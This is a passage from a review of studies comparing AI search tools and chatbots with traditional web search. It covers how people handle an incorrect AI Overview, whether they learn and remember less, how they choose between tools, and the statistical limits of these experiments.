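The results did not support Bink and colleagues' predictions that the assistant would lead to more right answers, more confidence, more queries and more pages viewed. The researchers suggest that the assistant may still have reduced the harm from the wrong Overview, since the group that had it did not differ significantly from the group with links only. But the assistant group was 14 points less accurate than the links-only group, with a 95% confidence interval from almost no difference to a deficit of about 28 points. Its nine-point gain over the group with the Overview alone is just as uncertain, with an interval from about −6 to +24 points, so the assistant may have helped a little, a lot or not at all.

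The assistant was designed to encourage people to look at sources, but it seems to have led them to open fewer. Its group opened 0.69 results per person, 59% fewer than the group with links only and 43% fewer than the group with the Overview alone. These figures include people who opened nothing. The published averages look better, but they match the 311 recorded clicks only if those people are left out.

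Time is the most likely reason. The researchers expected the study to take about seven minutes and paid participants £1. Nearly everyone in the third group used the assistant, usually before searching, and the conversations lasted three minutes on average. By then many people probably wanted to finish. Several complained that they had expected an answer, and one told the assistant, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Others said it had made them think. The advice might help them with later searches if they remembered it, but one short session could not show this.

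The assistant also had no access to people's queries or the results on their screens. It could recommend checking sources but could not identify which one contradicted the Overview, so people had to find that evidence themselves.

People who opened at least one search result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none. However, many of the people who opened results were in the group that never saw the incorrect Overview, which explains some of the gap.

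The search results could also mislead people. Extracts that gave only a "yes" answer to the health question were about twice as common as those that gave only a "no". Of the first clicks after a query that went to either kind, 97% went to a "yes". Across all three groups, 89% of people were right about melatonin, where the answer is yes, but only 42% were right about antioxidants and 33% about traction. On those two questions, a person who distrusted the Overview and opened the most inviting result would often have found a page with the same answer.

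## Do people learn less when AI gathers the information?

In several experiments, people who researched a topic with AI search later wrote less substantial advice about it than people who used a search engine. The few tests of what people remembered had less clear results.

A student can hand in a chatbot's perfect explanation of why bread rises and be unable to repeat it the next day. To measure learning, researchers have to take the tool away and see what the person can still do. Most of the experiments described so far ended when participants handed in their answers, so they measured only task performance.

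### Why might searching teach more than reading an answer?

Suppose someone wants to plant a vegetable garden. With traditional search, they might read on one page that tomatoes should be planted outside after the last frost, look up the frost date on a second, and find a third that recommends starting the seeds indoors. To turn this into a plan, they have to remember what they read, decide which parts matter and fit them together, which gives them practice in thinking about gardening. An AI answer contains the finished plan, so the user can skip that practice.

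Yun, one of the researchers who tested this idea, told his university, New Mexico State University, that traditional search makes people "pose queries, compare sources and synthesize". In a very small study, *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning*, Guan and Wang (2025) watched five students research one topic with Bing and another with Bing Copilot. With Bing, the students grouped and labelled the information they collected. With Copilot, they mostly highlighted the parts they wanted and discarded the rest, which was quicker but required less thought about how the parts were related.

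Psychologists call obstacles that improve learning "desirable difficulties", but not all obstacles improve it. Someone overwhelmed by twenty contradictory pages may learn less than someone who reads one clear explanation, and a chatbot can also explain a point again in simpler words. The theory therefore predicts that AI search harms learning when it removes useful effort and helps when it removes confusion.

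### Advice for a friend

The largest test comes from two marketing professors. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, report seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes the first four:

1. A group of 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. They learned about it from Google or ChatGPT, then wrote their advice.
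2. Another 1,979 people did the same task but could type only one query. Everyone got the same results, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary.
3. People researched how to lead a healthier life, using either Google's ordinary search or its AI Overview.
4. A new set of people rated the advice from the third experiment.

The people who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They put less thought and time into the advice they wrote, and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter, contained less original content and varied less from person to person. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 readers, who did not know how the writers had done their research, found the AI users' advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy,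 and were less willing to follow it.

The second experiment gives the best evidence on why the summary group's advice was thinner. Both groups had the same facts, so a difference in information can't explain it. The difference also remained in an experiment where the AI summaries came with live web links. Links can give people the practice they miss by reading a summary only if they open them, and in other studies few people do.

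The same facts take longer to read when they are spread over several websites, though, and the summary groups spent less time learning. So the experiment can't separate the benefit of combining sources from the benefit of spending longer on the subject. This matters in practice because someone who learned 80% as much from a summary in half the time would be learning 1.6 times as fast, and could use the time saved to read more.

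Melumad writes in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, an article for general readers, that AI summaries were less educational "in virtually all the ways that matter". That goes further than the evidence described here, which consists of people's own reports, the time they spent and the advice they wrote. People who worked harder may feel they learned more, whether or not they did. Someone who knows plenty can also write short advice to save effort, and participants earned the same whatever the quality of their advice. Melumad and Yun suggest that shallow knowledge leads people to put less effort into their advice, but an easy research task could also make people less inclined to work hard at the writing. A supervised quiz with a bonus for right answers would help distinguish these explanations.

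The size of the effect matters as well. With about 552 people in each group, the first experiment would find a difference statistically significant if it were larger than roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{552}+\frac{1}{552}} \approx 0.12$$

standard deviations, which is very small. The large samples make it unlikely that the results are due to chance, but a significant result in a sample this size can still be a small one.

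### Less effort and fewer arguments

In April and May 2023, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (*Cognitive ease at a cost*, 2024) randomly assigned 91 students at a German university to use either Google or ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Both groups had exactly 20 minutes to find out whether a fictional friend, Paul, should worry about nanoparticles in his sunscreen. The students then wrote him a recommendation without notes, web pages or the chat.

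The researchers measured three kinds of cognitive load. Extraneous load comes from the way information is presented, such as picking out the relevant parts of a cluttered page. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the subject. Germane load is the effort of building an understanding, so in theory it is the useful kind.

| | ChatGPT | Google | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraneous load (out of 7) | 3.00 | 3.96 | Yes |
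| Intrinsic load (out of 7) | 3.16 | 4.43 | Yes |
| Germane load (out of 7) | 3.14 | 4.79 | Yes |
| Relevant points in the justification (out of 7) | 1.20 | 1.87 | Yes |
| Recommended the sunscreen | 64% | 51% | No |

ChatGPT reduced germane load, the effort that goes into understanding, more than it reduced other types of cognitive load. Removing only useless effort would have left students more capacity for understanding. The Google group also made about 0.67 more relevant points per person (95% confidence interval roughly 0.3 to 1.1).

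That score measures breadth more than correctness. Students got a point for mentioning that the risks are low and another for mentioning that they are high or uncertain. Both groups did badly, averaging fewer than two of the seven points. They may also have studied for different lengths of time despite the equal time limit, since Stadler and colleagues suspect that some ChatGPT users finished early and had to wait.

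The researchers also tested whether germane load explains the weaker justifications. They found a significant indirect effect of the tool through germane load (0.15) and no significant direct effect (0.19), and concluded that germane load accounts for the whole difference. But the direct effect is the larger of the two. By their own estimates, the share that runs through germane load is

$$\frac{0.15}{0.15+0.19} \approx 44\%$$

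The rest could have other causes, and 91 students are too few to rule them out. The measure is also doubtful. In the example Stadler and colleagues give from the germane load scale, students rate their agreement that it was difficult to connect the central content. A student who agrees may have been working hard to understand the subject, or may just have been confused.

The two sets of experiments seem to conflict on originality. Melumad and Yun found that AI users' advice was more alike, while Stadler and colleagues found no significant difference in how varied the recommendations were. Much of this is explained by how they measured similarity. Melumad and Yun compared the texts themselves. Stadler and colleagues sorted recommendations into "for", "against" and "neutral", so two students who reached the same verdict for different reasons would look as similar as two who copied the same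 sentence.

### Essays and brain activity

The best-known study in this area, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), is also one of the smallest. In it, 54 people wrote essays with a language model, a search engine or no tool, with 18 people in each group. According to The Decoder's *MIT study shows cognitive debt through ChatGPT*, they were mostly students from the Boston area, the model was GPT-4o and the search group had no AI-generated answers. Each person stayed in the same group for three writing sessions, while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity.

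Connectivity, a measure of how strongly the signals at different electrodes are related, was strongest in the group without tools, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays. After the first session, 15 of the 18 reported difficulty quoting from their essays, and none produced a correct quotation. Kosmyna and colleagues call the long-term drawbacks of relying on AI "cognitive debt".

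The quotation result is the most useful here because it compares AI with search directly. The ChatGPT group did significantly worse than the search group, which did no worse than people who wrote without any tool. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on the study, point out that this fits poorly with the idea that delegating more work creates more cognitive debt, since the search group also used a tool and showed no impairment.

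But failing to quote a sentence doesn't show that someone failed to learn the subject. People who paste in a paragraph have little reason to know its exact wording, and they may still understand the argument. Their low sense of ownership could also accurately reflect how much they wrote themselves. The quotation problem shrank over time, whereas a debt that builds up with use should have made it worse. By the third session, only six of the 18 ChatGPT users still failed to quote correctly, perhaps because they knew the question was coming.

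The brain recordings are harder to interpret. Stanković and colleagues calculate that the design needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a strict standard, but even the more usual 80% would require about 100. The original researchers also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. If there were no real differences, about 50 of 1,000 tests would come out significant by chance. The researchers say they corrected for this where several comparisons were involved, but don't explain exactly how. The ranking of the groups also varied, with ChatGPT users showing stronger connectivity than search users in some frequency bands. And weaker connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation rather than a loss of ability.

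In a fourth session, 18 of the participants switched conditions. Former ChatGPT users wrote without help and showed weaker brain connectivity in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as a lasting effect. However, everyone was writing on a topic they had written about before, and no comparison group kept its old tool on a familiar topic. The paper's results section and discussion also give conflicting accounts of which of the two groups quoted more accurately. The search group took no part in the switch, so this session can't show whether regularly using ChatGPT leaves people worse off than regularly using Google. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that scientists have also warned against reading too much into the experiment.

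### When ChatGPT users gave the best answers

A study of medical teaching seems to suggest the opposite. *Communication-Based Teaching on Childhood Obesity and the Planetary Health Diet* (Festl-Wietek, Schröpel and colleagues, 2026) studied 359 second-year students at the University of Tübingen in the 2023–24 academic year. The researchers randomly divided the students in each of 13 courses into four groups, each with a different source: ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, Google, teaching videos or scientific papers chosen in advance. The groups had 30 minutes to prepare a conversation with the father of a boy with obesity and answer five questions, such as what causes the condition.

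| Source | Match with the model answers (out of 130) | Extra correct facts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 107 | 262 |
| Videos | 100 | 92 |
| Google | 97 | 262 |
| Scientific papers | 60 | 122 |

The 130 points are the total for all 13 courses, so ChatGPT's lead over Google comes to less than one point out of ten per course. Festl-Wietek and colleagues ran no significance tests. Each source had only 13 groups of about seven students, and a few strong groups could account for a gap that small. The papers scored lower by a wider margin, but reading papers takes time and the students had half an hour.

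The groups wrote their answers during the research period, with the source in front of them, and nobody tested them afterwards, although the researchers describe the scores as a measure of knowledge acquisition. The saved chats from nine courses show that students typed the worksheet questions into ChatGPT almost unchanged, and in five courses they then asked it to shorten its replies. The 107 points therefore largely measure how well GPT-3.5 answered five textbook questions. The result is good evidence that ChatGPT helped students complete the worksheet, but weak evidence of what they could have told the boy's father without it.

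Other studies did test learning and found benefits. Bink and colleagues describe an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which people who had chat alongside traditional search learned more, measured immediately after the task, even though they interacted with fewer search results. Many used the chat to save time and get information that was easy to understand. The vocational students in the experiment by Ma and colleagues also did best on a new problem when they had both tools. People can keep searching after they get an AI answer, and a simple explanation at the start may make later pages easier to follow.

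### What do people remember later?

The most direct recent test comes from Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Engaging With AI*. They asked people to write short answers to 12 questions, such as what the main environmental threats to sea turtles are. One group used Google without AI Overviews, while the other used Phi-3, a small language model, and could check its answers on the web. About half an hour after the last question, everyone took a memory test they hadn't been told about. The analysis covers 29 people who used Google and 27 who used the chatbot.

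| | Chatbot | Google | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the written answers | 54.1% | 53.0% | No |
| Effort (out of 5) | 2.2 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Websites opened per question | 0.6 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Score on the memory test | 43.3% | 50.6% | No |

The chatbot group did work of the same quality with less effort. They remembered somewhat less, but that difference could be due to chance. If scores varied by about 20 percentage points between people, as the published figures suggest, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in the chatbot's favour to 18 in Google's. Marois and colleagues also report a Bayes factor. It shows that the results were about 2.4 times as likely if the tools made no difference as if they did, which isn't strong evidence for either hypothesis.

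How people used the tools was more closely related to memory. Those who visited more websites remembered more in both groups, and those who copied and pasted more of their answers remembered less. The 17 chatbot users who checked at least one answer on the web scored 51.2% on the memory test, about the same as the Google group, while the ten who never checked scored 29.8%. However, people chose whether to check, so the ten may have been less interested. Repeating the analysis with Bayes factors also gives only weak support for this difference.

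Doing a task well may also be a weaker sign of learning when people use a chatbot. In the Google group, people who wrote better answers remembered more (a correlation of 0.55), but in the chatbot group, answer quality had almost no relation to memory (0.07). This may be because people can get a good answer from a chatbot without understanding the subject, which is harder to do when writing one from web pages. With fewer than 30 people per group, though, the two correlations could differ this much by chance.

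*Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?* (2024) reports a larger experiment in which 92 participants each learned with books, a search engine and a chatbot. They understood the material better immediately after using the search engine or the chatbot than after using books. A later test did not show the long-term disadvantage that teachers and students had feared.

How much people learn may depend on which part of the work they give to the AI. Marois and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Ju in which people read an article, summarised it and answered questions about it. Those who had an AI write the summary, the step in which people combine what they have read, gave 25.1% fewer correct answers than those who worked alone. Those who had a chatbot guide their reading gave 12% fewer. Neither group used a search engine.

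### Is there any evidence over months?

AI users reported less effort in both experiments that compared AI with Google. They also wrote less substantial advice. The evidence on originality is mixed, and the evidence on recall is inconclusive. Hardly anyone has measured whether people who learn with AI search know less several months later. The essay experiment spanned four months, but participants wrote new essays each time and were not tested on what they had learned at the start.

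The closest evidence comes from schoolwork rather than search. *PAUSE* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. The result is worrying, but the students were not randomly assigned to use AI, and other things changed over the decade. Students also lose more practice when a chatbot does an exercise for them than when it gathers information.

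Research on AI teaching aids is more encouraging. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025, which combine the results of many studies and generally link AI use to better achievement. It also notes that there are no longitudinal studies of the long-term effects yet. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines 12 randomised trials of personalised learning aids built on language models. On average, the aids raised knowledge scores by 0.53 standard deviations. However, the trials varied so much that the predicted range for a new one runs from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88, and the paper rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. A program designed to teach can ask questions and hold back answers, which ordinary AI search usually doesn't do.

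A proper test would randomly assign people to learn a subject with AI search or traditional search, record how long they spent, and test them without any tools after a day and again after several months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, it would need about 390 people per group at the final test. If four in ten dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,300 people in total. They would also have to choose subjects that participants were unlikely to look up again, because many people in the traditional search group would keep using AI for everything else during those months.

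## Which tool do people choose when they can use both?

Many people use both a chatbot and a search engine when they have access to both. Their choice depends partly on how easy a tool is to use and how sure they already feel. Studies so far have found no clear gain in accuracy from having both. Most experiments can't test these questions because they give each person only one tool.

### Results between the two tools

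Xu and colleagues' December 2023 revision of their paper added a second randomised experiment in which participants could use both ChatGPT and Google. The outcomes fell between those for ChatGPT alone and Google alone, and participants often picked the tool that suited the task.

These two findings fit together less well than they seem to. Someone who always picked the better tool for each task should get more right answers than people with only one tool. The first experiment's averages give an idea of how many more. Using ChatGPT for the space question and the booking sites, and Google for the fact-checking, would give a score of

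$$\frac{10.00 + 9.81 + 8.37}{3} = 9.39$$

out of ten, compared with 8.55 for ChatGPT alone and 8.77 for Google alone. It would take 16.0 minutes, compared with 11.35 and 18.75. Tossing a coin before each task would give a score of 8.66 in about 15 minutes.

If people chose the right tool for each task, their time would fall between the times for the two tools, but a score between the two is closer to what choosing at random would produce. People may have chosen well on some tasks and badly on others, for instance by using ChatGPT to check facts because it was quicker.

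### Early combined interfaces

In *How does AI chat change search behaviors?*, Capra and Arguello put Bing results and a GPT-3.5 chatbot side by side on one screen. In March 2023, they watched ten students use this interface to learn about osmosis, choose five measures for judging a stock and research income inequality in the US.

Some students ignored the chatbot, including a skilled searcher. Some asked it a specific question that came up while they were reading a web page. Others started with it to get an overview and a list of terms, then looked up the terms with Bing.

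Several students found the chatbot easier to believe when it agreed with what they already knew, and wanted to check its answers on unfamiliar subjects. But two said the 20-minute limit made them rely on it more than they normally would, and one of them pasted its answers into their notes as time ran out. Chatbots were new to most of the students, and this one gave no sources. It also answered every web query automatically, which one student felt forced them to use it.

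In *Search+Chat*, Yang, Urgo and colleagues later ran a larger experiment with a similar screen. They randomly assigned 40 students to use either only a search engine or a search engine plus a GPT-3.5 chatbot, and gave them 40 minutes to learn about osmosis and diffusion. The students took the same test before the task, right after it and a week later. The last two rows of the table show the percentage of the possible improvement that students achieved. For example, a student whose test score rose from 50% to 75% would have achieved 50% of the possible improvement.

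| Median | Search only | Search and chatbot | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results opened | 9.5 | 5 | Yes |
| Minutes spent on web pages | 21.4 | 13.2 | Yes |
| Improvement straight after | 26% | 47% | No |
| Improvement a week later | 17% | 38% | No |

In Yang and colleagues' study, students who had both tools sent more queries to the chatbot (170) than to the search engine (131), even though they trusted the chatbot's information less than the search results. Yang and colleagues describe the later difference in learning as less pronounced, but the gap between the medians was 21 percentage points both times. Each group had only 20 people, so the chatbot may have helped a lot or not at all.

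### Choosing a tool for health questions

*Blending Queries and Conversations* (Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler, 2025) used almost the same screen to study why people choose one tool or the other. The researchers recruited 22 people through a German university and personal contacts, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and showed no sources.

Each person answered four yes-or-no health questions before and after searching. Three of these questions also appear in Bink and colleagues' experiment with the incorrect AI Overview.

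| Does it help? | Right answer | Search only | Chatbot only | Both | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealants for tooth decay | Yes | 32% | 32% | 36% | 77% | 100% |
| Melatonin for jet lag | Yes | 36% | 27% | 36% | 55% | 95% |
| Antioxidants for female infertility | No | 27% | 14% | 59% | 64% | 36% |
| Traction for lower back pain | No | 23% | 5% | 73% | 59% | 14% |

Across the four questions, participants gave 56 correct answers out of 88 before searching and 54 afterwards. Their average confidence rose from 2.5 to 5.5 out of 7.

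People who used only the chatbot had felt surer of their answer beforehand (3.47 out of 7) than people who used both tools (2.2). The groups showed no such difference in whether that first answer was right. Differences between the questions account for about half of the confidence gap, based on the average confidence for each question. People felt surest about sealants and melatonin, and they also used the chatbot alone most often on those questions. The rest of the gap suggests that people who already had an answer in mind were more willing to rely on a chatbot alone to confirm it.

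Some participants trusted the chatbot too much. One said it gave no source and they couldn't check the answer, but they would still trust it "100%". In the 17 cases where people used only the chatbot, just one person tried to verify its answer. That person asked it for supporting studies and ended up with the right answer.

Some people moved towards the chatbot as they gained experience. One participant, who had struggled to piece together information in the earlier tasks, came to like the chatbot because it was easy to use. This person also called its answers "much more reliable", but got the question wrong. After a few tasks, people can find a chatbot easy to use and still not know when it fails.

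### Did ChatGPT Search reduce ordinary searching?

*Answering Without Referring* (Shi, Zhu and Gu, 2026) studied this choice at a much larger scale, using records of web browsing on American home computers between October 2024 and July 2025. During that time, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Search, which let ChatGPT retrieve information from the web. Paying subscribers got it on 31 October 2024, free users with an account on 16 December, and people without an account on 5 February 2025.

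These dates are useful because OpenAI chose them, not the households. If people's searching changes when they gain access, the change is less likely to come from a new job or a school project. Other things also change over time, so the researchers subtracted the change in a comparison group:

$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here *T* is the average number of weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo in households that gained access, and *C* is the average in the comparison group.

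The July 2026 version of the paper compared households that gained access with households that had used neither ChatGPT nor its competitor Claude. Those that gained access made 3.14 fewer searches a week, a fall of 9.4%. But OpenAI's dates don't make the two groups alike, because people who already used ChatGPT in 2024 may have been moving from search engines to AI anyway. When the researchers compared ChatGPT users with and without accounts, the fall was only 4.9%.

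The November revision no longer reports an overall fall. It covers only the February change and compares 945 households that had used ChatGPT without an account to 429 that had used Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT. The Gemini households are a better match because they had also taken up AI. The estimated effect was 0.00 searches a week, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.7 to 3.7. That estimate shows no sign of a fall, but the interval is wide enough to include one as large as the July estimate.

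Households that had made fewer than about 18.5 searches a week did search less, making 3.71 fewer searches, a drop of about 36%. Households that searched more showed no clear change. Shi and colleagues suggest that lighter searchers replaced some searches with ChatGPT.

The recorded ChatGPT use looks too small to explain the drop in searches. It rose by only 0.109 sessions a week in the lighter-searching households, so each extra session would have had to replace 34 searches. Once ChatGPT could look things up, sessions that would have happened anyway could also have replaced searches. But in the July version's data, the average ChatGPT household had only about seven recorded sessions in ten months. Either the records miss a lot of ChatGPT use, or something else reduced these households' searching.

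The researchers also followed 1,008 households that started using ChatGPT during the study. In the first month, these households made about nine more searches a week than households that had not yet started. After 20 to 30 weeks, they made about 14 fewer, a 39% drop from their earlier level.

The timing is a problem because people may try ChatGPT when they have a lot to look up, such as before an exam, and search less once the exam is over. That would explain an early rise in searching and a return to normal, but it would explain a fall below the earlier level only if the extra searching had begun before they tried ChatGPT.

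### How can nearly all ChatGPT users still use Google?

Southern reports Similarweb's finding that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. These users may be searching less, because the figure counts anyone who uses Google at all. A household that goes from 34 searches a week to 31, or even to one, still counts as a Google user.

The total number of searches can also hide a change among ChatGPT users. In the browsing records, at most 7.9% of households used ChatGPT in a given month, while about 49% used Google. Suppose that all the ChatGPT households also used Google, searched as much as other households and then cut their searches by 9.4%. Google's total would fall by

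$$\frac{7.9}{49} \times 9.4\% \approx 1.5\%$$

A change that small would be easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. Many more people use AI search now, so the same reduction per user would have a larger effect.

People also have reasons to keep using search engines. A chatbot can solve an equation, but someone who wants to watch a YouTube video or join a Reddit discussion has to visit the site. In the July version, Shi and colleagues found that people used ChatGPT more than Google around visits to reference sites, and less around visits to social media and online marketplaces. After the February change, search engines sent an estimated 46% fewer visits to online tools, while visits sent to social media showed no clear change. The estimate for tools is uncertain because another statistical method gave a smaller drop that could be due to chance.

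Habit and taste also affect which tool people choose, as with the people who got out of AI Mode when they were forced to use it. In the experiment by Kaiser and colleagues, more people preferred Google than ChatGPT, and preferring ChatGPT depended more on personality than preferring Google did.

### Does a free choice lead to better answers?

In the think-aloud study, people who used both tools on a question seemed to do worst, with 47% of their answers right, compared with 77% for search alone and 76% for the chatbot alone. But people mostly used both tools on the two hard questions. If every group had matched the average accuracy on each question, the scores would have been 50% for both tools, 67% for search alone and 82% for the chatbot alone. With so few people, the remaining differences could easily be due to chance.

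Participants relied on the chatbot alone less often where it failed, in 4 of 44 cases on antioxidants and traction compared with 13 of 44 on sealants and melatonin. But using both tools did not prevent wrong answers, and Mayerhofer and colleagues found almost no correlation between trying to verify an answer and getting it right. One likely reason is that web pages could also mislead them. In the experiment by Bink and colleagues, the search results leaned towards "yes", the wrong answer to both hard questions.

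Allu and Kagan predicted that people with both AI and ordinary filters would choose better events than people with filters alone, but found no significant difference on any measure.

Other results are more favourable, but they come from vocational students whom Ma and colleagues had told to check claims, and from students who chose to combine tools on Rahman and colleagues' English tests.

Simple arithmetic shows why a second tool may add so little. Suppose that each tool answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right 64% of the time, and they disagree 32% of the time. A user who consults both and tosses a coin when they disagree will be right

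$$0.64 + 0.5 \times 0.32 = 80\%$$

of the time, no more often than with one tool. A user who can pick the right side in three out of four disagreements will be right 88% of the time. If the tools tend to make the same mistakes, as seems to have happened with the traction question, there is less to gain.

Users also have to consult the second tool to discover that the two disagree. In the think-aloud study, eight people switched from search to the chatbot a total of twelve times because the search results hadn't given them what they wanted. People rarely left the chatbot for that reason, because it always gave them an answer. They went back to the search engine when they doubted the answer, so those who believed a wrong answer had no reason to switch.

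## How far do these results apply beyond the experiment that produced them?

An experiment on AI search tests a particular group of people on a few questions, using the tools available at the time. The results may differ with other people, questions or tools, and a small experiment can miss a real difference even among its own participants.

### How small a difference can an experiment detect?

An experiment's power is its chance of producing a statistically significant result when a difference of a given size is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the smallest difference that reaches this power, in standard deviations, is about

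$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

With 48 people in one group and 47 in the other, the experiment by Xu and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.57 standard deviations at the 5% significance level. That figure is 2.8 × 0.205, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance test and 0.84 for the 80% power, and 0.205 is the standard error for groups of this size. A difference that large would put the typical person in the better group ahead of about 72% of the other group. On the overall score, it is about 0.7 points out of ten.

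Xu and colleagues observed a gap of 0.22 points. If that were the true gap, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in seven. Any significant result would also exaggerate the gap, because with so few people a difference has to reach about 0.48 points to be significant.

The same formula gives these figures for other experiments that compared separate groups:

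| Experiment | People per group | Smallest difference with 80% power (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Khodakov | 14 | 1.06 |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | 18 | 0.93 |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 | 0.89 |
| Marois and colleagues | 27 and 29 | 0.75 |
| Ma and colleagues | 32 | 0.70 |
| Xu and colleagues | 47 and 48 | 0.57 |
| *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, first experiment | about 552 | 0.17 |
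| Kaiser and colleagues | about 750 | 0.14 |

Ma and colleagues made a similar calculation for their three groups and acknowledged that they could not reliably detect small effects. Only recruiting more people would fully solve this problem, and detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many participants.

### When does "no significant difference" mean "equal"?

Xu and colleagues write that ChatGPT users saved time while reaching "a same level of performance". Their test does not support the claim of equal performance, because it can only show whether the data rule out a difference of exactly zero.

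An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. The researchers first choose a margin, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then test whether the true difference could lie beyond the margin in either direction. With a 5% test on each side, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin. For the overall score, the published test statistic implies an interval of

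$$-0.22 \pm 1.66 \times 0.24 \approx -0.62 \text{ to } 0.18$$

The two tools count as equivalent with a margin of one point but not with a margin of half a point, because ChatGPT users could still be up to 0.6 points worse. Xu and colleagues did not set a margin, and anyone who sets one now could choose 0.7 because they know the tools would count as equivalent.

If the tools were equal, an equivalence test with a half-point margin would need about 95 people per group, twice as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of passing. A quarter-point margin would need about 380 per group. Even then, the result would apply only to the average score across these three tasks, under the scoring rule that accepts homepages as flight links.

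### Are there enough questions?

Researchers sample questions as well as people, and most of these experiments have very few questions. ChatGPT's lead over Google in the 2023 experiment was 1.81 points on the first task, 0.07 on the second and −2.54 on the third. Suppose that these were three random draws from all the questions people look up. The leads have a standard deviation of 2.19 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the average lead on all questions is

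$$-0.22 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{2.19}{\sqrt{3}} \approx -5.7 \text{ to } 5.2$$

On a ten-point scale, we can conclude almost nothing from this result about which tool is better in general. Giving the same three tasks to ten thousand people would not help. The calculation is a little pessimistic, since Xu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks of different complexity, and everyday questions may vary less.

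Spatharioti and colleagues chose the question for their last car task because the model gets it wrong. That is a good way to study how people react to errors, but it cannot show how often errors mislead people. The task was also unusual as a search query. Among the Bing searches for 25 popular SUVs that the researchers examined from the first half of 2022, fewer than 0.4% named more than one car. Many of those searchers may have been comparing cars one query at a time, but the experiment gave participants a ready-made comparison that they could paste into the AI tool.

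Ma and colleagues prepared three tasks, on online shopping rules, food safety and battery safety. After a review by four experts and a pilot with 15 students, they used only the shopping task. Every student therefore worked on the same problem, but the results may not apply to food or battery safety, let alone to searching in general.

A better approach is to start from a list that someone else compiled. *Building factorial prompt matrices using query targets and configurable factor classes* (2026) describes a test, without human participants, in which researchers asked chatbots "What is X?" for each of 60 fungal diseases in an international classification. The subject is narrow, but the researchers could not favour a tool by picking diseases that suited it. For everyday search, the equivalent list would be a log of real queries.

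### Which part of the tool made the difference?

A person who moves from Google to ChatGPT gets a different model, page layout, set of sources, writing style and waiting time all at once. A comparison of whole products can't show which of these differences mattered, so nobody can use it to predict what will happen when the company changes one of them. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) notes a similar problem in tests without users. Most open models lack a search system comparable to those of commercial tools, so a direct comparison would mix up the model's ability with the design of the system around it.

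Some researchers have removed individual differences between AI and traditional search. The Washington Post experiment in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* and one of the learning experiments in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* held the information constant, and Spatharioti and colleagues removed the AI tool's ability to hold a conversation. These designs are better for finding causes, but they leave out features people use in real products, such as follow-up questions.

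Hiding AI Overviews leaves the rest of the page unchanged but also removes some information, so it does not cleanly test the effect of the summary alone. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports that 29.8% of the websites cited in Overviews did not appear in the first page of results, and that cited websites were generally more credible than the ones listed below the Overview.

A factorial experiment can separate the effects of several features by testing every combination of them. The fungal disease test crossed two OpenAI models with two levels of reasoning effort to see when the chatbot searched the web. An experiment with people could switch five features on or off, such as retrieval, links and follow-up questions, which makes 32 versions of the tool. Half of all participants would have each feature, so 784 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations for every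 feature. Testing whether one feature's effect depends on another takes about four times as many people for an effect of the same size.

### Is there AI in the "search engine" group?

The 2023 experiments could treat Google as a list of links because Google didn't introduce AI Overviews until 2024. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), 285 of 500 ordinary Reddit post titles (57%) produced an Overview when entered into Google. People assigned to use Google in an experiment may now get an AI answer more often than not, unless researchers prevent it.

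This makes the two groups more alike. Suppose that a share *s* of the Google group's searches show an Overview, and that an Overview has the same effect as the AI tool in the other group. The gap that researchers observe is then

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (1 - s)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

If *s* is 0.57, a true gap of ten percentage points would shrink to 4.3, and a study would need more than five times as many people to detect it. The gap would probably shrink less than this, because people skip some Overviews and a chatbot offers more than a summary.

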